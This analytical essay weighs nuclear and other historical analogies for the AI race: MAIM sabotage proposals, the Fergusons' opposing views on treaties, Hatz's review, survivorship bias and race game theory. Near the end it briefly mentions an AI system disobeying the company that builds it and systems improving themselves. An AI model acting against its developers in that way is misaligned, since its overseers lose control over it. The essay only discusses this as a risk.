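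The American government has been less interested in slowing down, and President Trump said in late September that the country would not do so. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. A few days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, with another exchange due by November. Neither arrangement limits what anyone can build, but the incident channel could build some of the confidence that the middle range of the game requires, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do after the Cuban missile crisis.

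China's draft export rules and Moonshot's filtering of its training data are evidence against the strong form of the premise, that nobody with a rival can hold back. Neither step required giving up much, though. China's draft leaves room for open models. Moonshot was not leading in hacking and promised only not to push that frontier, which is easier for a follower to promise than for a leader.

Britain may make the next attempt. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point" with AI. The Straits Times reports that he hopes for a global agreement and will put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 includes China, whereas the companies that backed Amodei's proposal in September were all American.

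## What a historical comparison can prove

If the G20 discusses limits on AI, someone will almost certainly bring up the atomic bomb. Writers have already used the comparison to argue for sabotaging a rival's AI projects, for signing a treaty with that rival, and against signing one. Since people can use it to argue for all three, it can't prove much by itself, though it may still be useful for something else.

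### What people want from the comparison

The argument for sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. They want governments to see AI as a matter of national security. They reject comparisons with electricity and the printing press because these "fail to emphasize" the danger to national security, and they prefer comparisons with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. So they chose their comparison partly for the conclusion it supports. A comparison chosen this way is a reasonable means of explaining a danger already established by other evidence, but it adds no evidence that the danger exists.

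The main proposal from Hendrycks and his co-authors is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. If a country tried to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks and at worst by striking its data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. They think the great powers are already in this position.

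The threat of nuclear retaliation stops a country from using weapons it already has, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop a country from building something. A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, though the United States and China could both retaliate against such an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that sabotage need not involve bombs. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but it only delayed Iran's programme.

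In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson uses nuclear history to argue for a treaty. He sees two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the companies with the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, and the American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the two governments to negotiate AI arms control.

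Niall Ferguson calls the comparison of AI with nuclear fission "admittedly imperfect", and notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up, which took until the 1970s. He thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind, and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. He may be right about China, but the Cold War is evidence against him, since the weaker side preferred to build more missiles first.

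*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026), published seventeen days later, reaches the opposite conclusion. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker, thinks nuclear arms control worked remarkably well. But he argues that governments could control nuclear weapons because the facilities that make them are hard to hide, whereas drone designs, chips and open AI models are already everywhere. Inspectors could not reliably tell whether a country was cheating, and they would have a perfect opportunity to spy. He therefore calls proposals for an AI treaty unwise and unlikely to succeed. He discloses stakes in six AI venture funds and in Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, though these don't make him wrong about inspection.

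The two Fergusons also disagree about the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. American forces used AI to find and hit thousands of targets, but Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats and a few drones and mines. Niall Ferguson concludes that AI-enabled power has limits and that the United States should restrain itself. Charles Ferguson concludes that the United States should have had tens of thousands of AI-guided drones a day, which might have kept the strait open. The war is recent and well documented, but nobody can rerun it with more drones to see who is right.

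People who mainly fear AI itself, rather than a rival's use of it, often cite another episode, the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which a small force defeated a much larger society. In their comparison, the Spaniards stand for the superintelligence and the Aztecs for every country, which suggests that nobody should want to win the race to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the conquest, but in their version the Spaniards stand for a country that alone has superintelligence, which suggests that a country should prevent its rival from winning.

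### A review of the nuclear comparisons

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched academic databases and the web for keywords, then followed up the reference lists. She sorted the works by the problem they address: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and safety regulation at home.

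Critics usually object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons, since it is software with many civilian uses and private companies develop most of it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that researchers mostly use the comparison for purposes that do not require close similarity.

One such purpose is to borrow concepts. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races in a mathematical model. In the model, investing in safety can increase the danger, because a developer that feels safer may release a less mature system sooner. The nuclear comparison can't show whether developers behave this way, which takes evidence about developers themselves.

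Another purpose is to learn what to avoid. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He therefore rejects the idea that an AI developer can rely on secrecy to give it time, and so leave most of its safety work until just before it has a very powerful system. Unlike borrowing concepts, this lesson depends on a similarity between the cases, because it holds only if AI companies leak at least as badly as Los Alamos did. They probably do, given how quickly competitors have reproduced their methods.

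Hatz adds that we can also learn from the differences between two cases. Many researchers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and concluded that inspectors would find software much harder to track than uranium. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He argues that inspectors could check chips instead, and that this might make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have solved.

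The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a plan which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on several things, including excessive secrecy and domestic politics, but also see the episode as proof that governments will briefly consider radical ideas in a crisis. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the plan's idea of international control. These conclusions are compatible, but the lesson each group draws depends heavily on which part of the story interests it.

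The review's sample probably favours the comparison. Hatz left out works that discuss it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations. These criteria would tend to exclude a short paper arguing that nuclear weapons offer no useful lessons. Hatz does report the sceptics' objections, but her finding that the comparison is useful comes mainly from people who already thought so.

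She also observes that earlier studies mostly examined the 1940s, when scientists were wondering whether a bomb was possible, while more recent ones examine later treaties and inspections. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may now change faster than researchers can finish their studies.

### Forgotten weapons

Weapons that spread are easier to remember than those that didn't, and hardly anyone who argues that one adopter forces the rest mentions the nuclear-powered bomber. The United States spent about a billion dollars between 1946 and 1961 trying to build one. In 1958 American press reports claimed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was already flying one. President Kennedy cancelled the programme anyway, and no country ever put such an aircraft into service.

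Histories can greatly overstate how often a new weapon forces rivals to adopt it, because they are more likely to record the weapons that did. As a made-up example, suppose that 20 of 100 new weapons forced rivals to adopt them. Those 20 led to wars and conquests, so histories record 18 of them. The other 80 came to little, and histories record only 12. Someone who reads all the histories finds 30 weapons, 18 of which forced adoption. That is 60 percent, three times the true share.

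In general, if a share $f$ of weapons forced adoption, and histories record a fraction $a$ of those and a fraction $b$ of the rest, the share that a reader sees is

$$\frac{af}{af + b(1-f)}.$$

| Share of the other 80 weapons recorded | Weapons in the histories | Of these, forced adoption | Share the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 30% | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 60% | 66 | 18 | 27% |
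| 90% | 90 | 18 | 20% |

The reader gets the right answer only if historians are equally likely to record weapons that forced adoption and weapons that did not. Even with ten times as many weapons, if recording habits stayed the same, the reader would find 300 weapons, 180 of which forced adoption, and would be more confident in the same wrong answer.

A historical comparison is weaker evidence when the writer chooses the examples. If only five weapons in 100 had ever forced adoption, someone could still write an essay about those five, and readers would have no way to tell how rare they were. Writers who fear AI create the same problem when they list hired soldiers who turned on their employers. The Mamluks did overthrow the dynasty that had bought them. But Swiss regiments served the kings of France for about three hundred years, and hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending Louis XVI's palace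 in 1792. Collections of technologies that people held back from, such as the one Maas has been compiling, have the opposite bias.

A fairer method is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every weapon one army tested in a given decade, and find out what happened to each. Milner and Solstad's study avoids part of the problem by covering slow adopters as well as fast ones. But it looks at technologies that succeeded, such as railways and telephones, so it can show what makes a useful technology spread faster, not how often new technologies spread at all.

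### A sample of one

According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the atomic bomb is a sample of one and that the historical record may be biased. Ord adds that history has no direct counterfactuals, so we can't see what would have happened if, say, the United States had stopped work when it learned that Germany had no bomb.

A single case is not worthless. Suppose you are undecided between two theories. In one, a rival matches a decisive weapon within five years 90 percent of the time, and in the other it does so 50 percent of the time. Then you learn that the Soviet Union matched the bomb in four years. The probability of the first theory should rise from 50 percent to

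$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 64\%.$$

Three separate cases like this would raise it to about 85 percent. But the nine nuclear states are not nine separate cases, because several built on the help or secrets of an earlier one. A different start in 1942 would have changed much of what followed.

Even with many cases, each outcome has several causes. Abiri, a law professor whose criticism of the AI race appears below, argues that regulation need not hurt an industry because environmental standards did not kill carmakers but "created Tesla and BYD". Standards surely helped those companies, but so did government subsidies and cheaper batteries. A critic of regulation could be equally selective by citing nuclear power, where strict rules raised costs.

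### Whether talk of a race causes one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, gave an early warning that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. They still thought the race was real. Companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

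*Killer Apps* (2019), from Scharre's think tank CNAS, argues that the story of an AI arms race misrepresents the risks and creates new ones. It says the real danger for each country is that everyone will rush to use unsafe systems because they think they are in a race, rather than that the country will fall behind.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the biggest technology companies spread the story of an AI race through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is China winning "global dominance". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that leads in AI vanish within months, so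 a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the American government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

All this shows that companies and politicians find race talk useful, but not that it changes what anyone does. Companies might spend just as much on AI for the profits alone, and a politician who dislikes regulation can find other reasons to oppose it. Abiri notes that supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Congress rejected the ban, so the argument doesn't always work.

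Somewhat better evidence comes from May 2026. According to Niall Ferguson, President Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. In June he signed a weaker version, which asked some companies to submit models 30 days before release. But his former adviser David Sacks had also lobbied against the order, so it is hard to say whether competition with China was why Trump postponed it or only the reason he gave.

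A more convincing test would look for cases where a government was wrong about its rival. If a government changes its plans because of a threat that did not exist, the rival's behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Britain's naval panic of 1909 is a good example, because Britain doubled its order for dreadnoughts in response to a German acceleration that was imaginary. The missile gap is a weaker one, because the American build-up continued after the government knew that the gap did not exist. These cases suggest that false beliefs can make an existing race worse, though Germany and the Soviet Union were real rivals. For AI, the equivalent would be a mistaken report about Chinese progress that led the United States to change a budget or abandon a safety rule. Nobody seems to have documented a clear case.

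Denying a real race can also be dangerous. The first Soviet bomb took American intelligence by surprise. Charles Ferguson argues that the United States and Europe made this mistake with drones. By 2024 the war in Ukraine had shown what drones could do, but in December 2025 the Pentagon was planning to increase production to only 300,000 by 2027. Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 a day, so it would build that many in a month or less.

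This is a good argument for adopting a weapon already known to work, but a weak one for racing to invent superintelligence. His own examples also weaken his claim that AI strongly favours major powers. Ukraine has held off a much larger country, and Iran, by his account, defeated the United States. He attributes both results to the incompetence of the larger side. That may be true, but his claim is hard to test if he explains every exception by incompetence.

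An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence is no reason for comfort about AI, because the first country to build artificial general intelligence would win everything. On this view, Washington and Beijing would both race even if they knew that the technology was likely to destroy them, a situation the article calls the "suicide region".

The two-player game with a risk of ruin shows what this requires. Suppose the risk is one half and losing the race is as bad as ruin, so a side that holds back while its rival adopts gets 0. If the rival adopts, adopting too is worth $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$, so the article is right about that case. But if the rival holds back, adopting alone is worth $4 \times \tfrac12 = 2$, while holding back is worth 3. If both sides hold back, then, neither gains by switching. The race becomes unavoidable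 only if winning alone is worth more than 6, which is twice the value of a world in which neither side has the technology. People who think each side is bound to race are therefore claiming something about how much the other side wants to rule the world. They should have evidence for that claim, and the history of the bomb can supply only a little.

### Testing one sentence

People in AI often say something like "once one lab builds it, everyone must". This sounds like a historical law, so it is worth checking how much history supports it.

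The comparison is usually with the atomic bomb, or with the revolver in casual conversation. The revolver is a poor choice, since for ten years hardly anyone wanted one. The bomb is better evidence for "builds it", because the Soviet Union built one in direct response to the United States. Muskets in New Zealand are better evidence for "everyone", since almost every tribe ended up buying them. But the tribes bought finished weapons and didn't develop their own, so no single case supports the whole claim.

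For the comparison to hold, a group without the technology must suffer a loss that it can avoid only by getting the technology. For a Māori tribe the loss was land, freedom or life, while for an AI company it is customers, investors and researchers. These losses can destroy a company, but its employees would find other jobs. A company can also survive by doing something else, such as selling products built on another company's model, as thousands of firms already do.

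AI differs from weapons in other ways. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons and battleships because AI is software with many uses, and expects many separate races instead of one. A company could therefore lose at writing software and still do well in medicine. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so "everyone" can mean at most a few dozen. An AI system might also disobey the company that builds it, which is the danger in Grace's story of the wooden horses. Probably the most important difference is that American companies are all subject to one government. American courts stopped Colt's competitors from copying his revolver, while no court could have ordered the Soviet Union to stop arming. If "must" means that no authority can hold the companies back, the claim is false for companies within one country and is really about the United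 States and China.

Recent events support part of the claim. In 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and gave access to more than 50 organisations instead of the public. Niall Ferguson thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may soon have matched it, and reports that OpenAI also gave defenders of critical systems access first. So a rival quickly built something similar, but it also imitated the restraint. OpenAI had been working on such models for years, so Mythos did not force it to build one.

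The evidence supports a much more modest claim. Once one lab shows that something is possible, the few others with enough chips will probably build something similar within about a year, unless a government stops all of them.

Several findings would change that verdict. It would be evidence of compulsion if a lab's internal records showed that it had decided not to build a certain kind of system, then reversed the decision because a competitor had gone ahead. So would the collapse of a well-funded lab that held back for six months, caught up, and still could not recover. If the leading lab's advantage began to grow every month instead of shrinking, perhaps because its systems were improving themselves, the claim that others must follow would be closer to the truth, at least for anyone who still had time to respond. A law that limited all the labs in one country would be strong evidence against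 the claim if they obeyed it for several years without losing their lead to foreign competitors.
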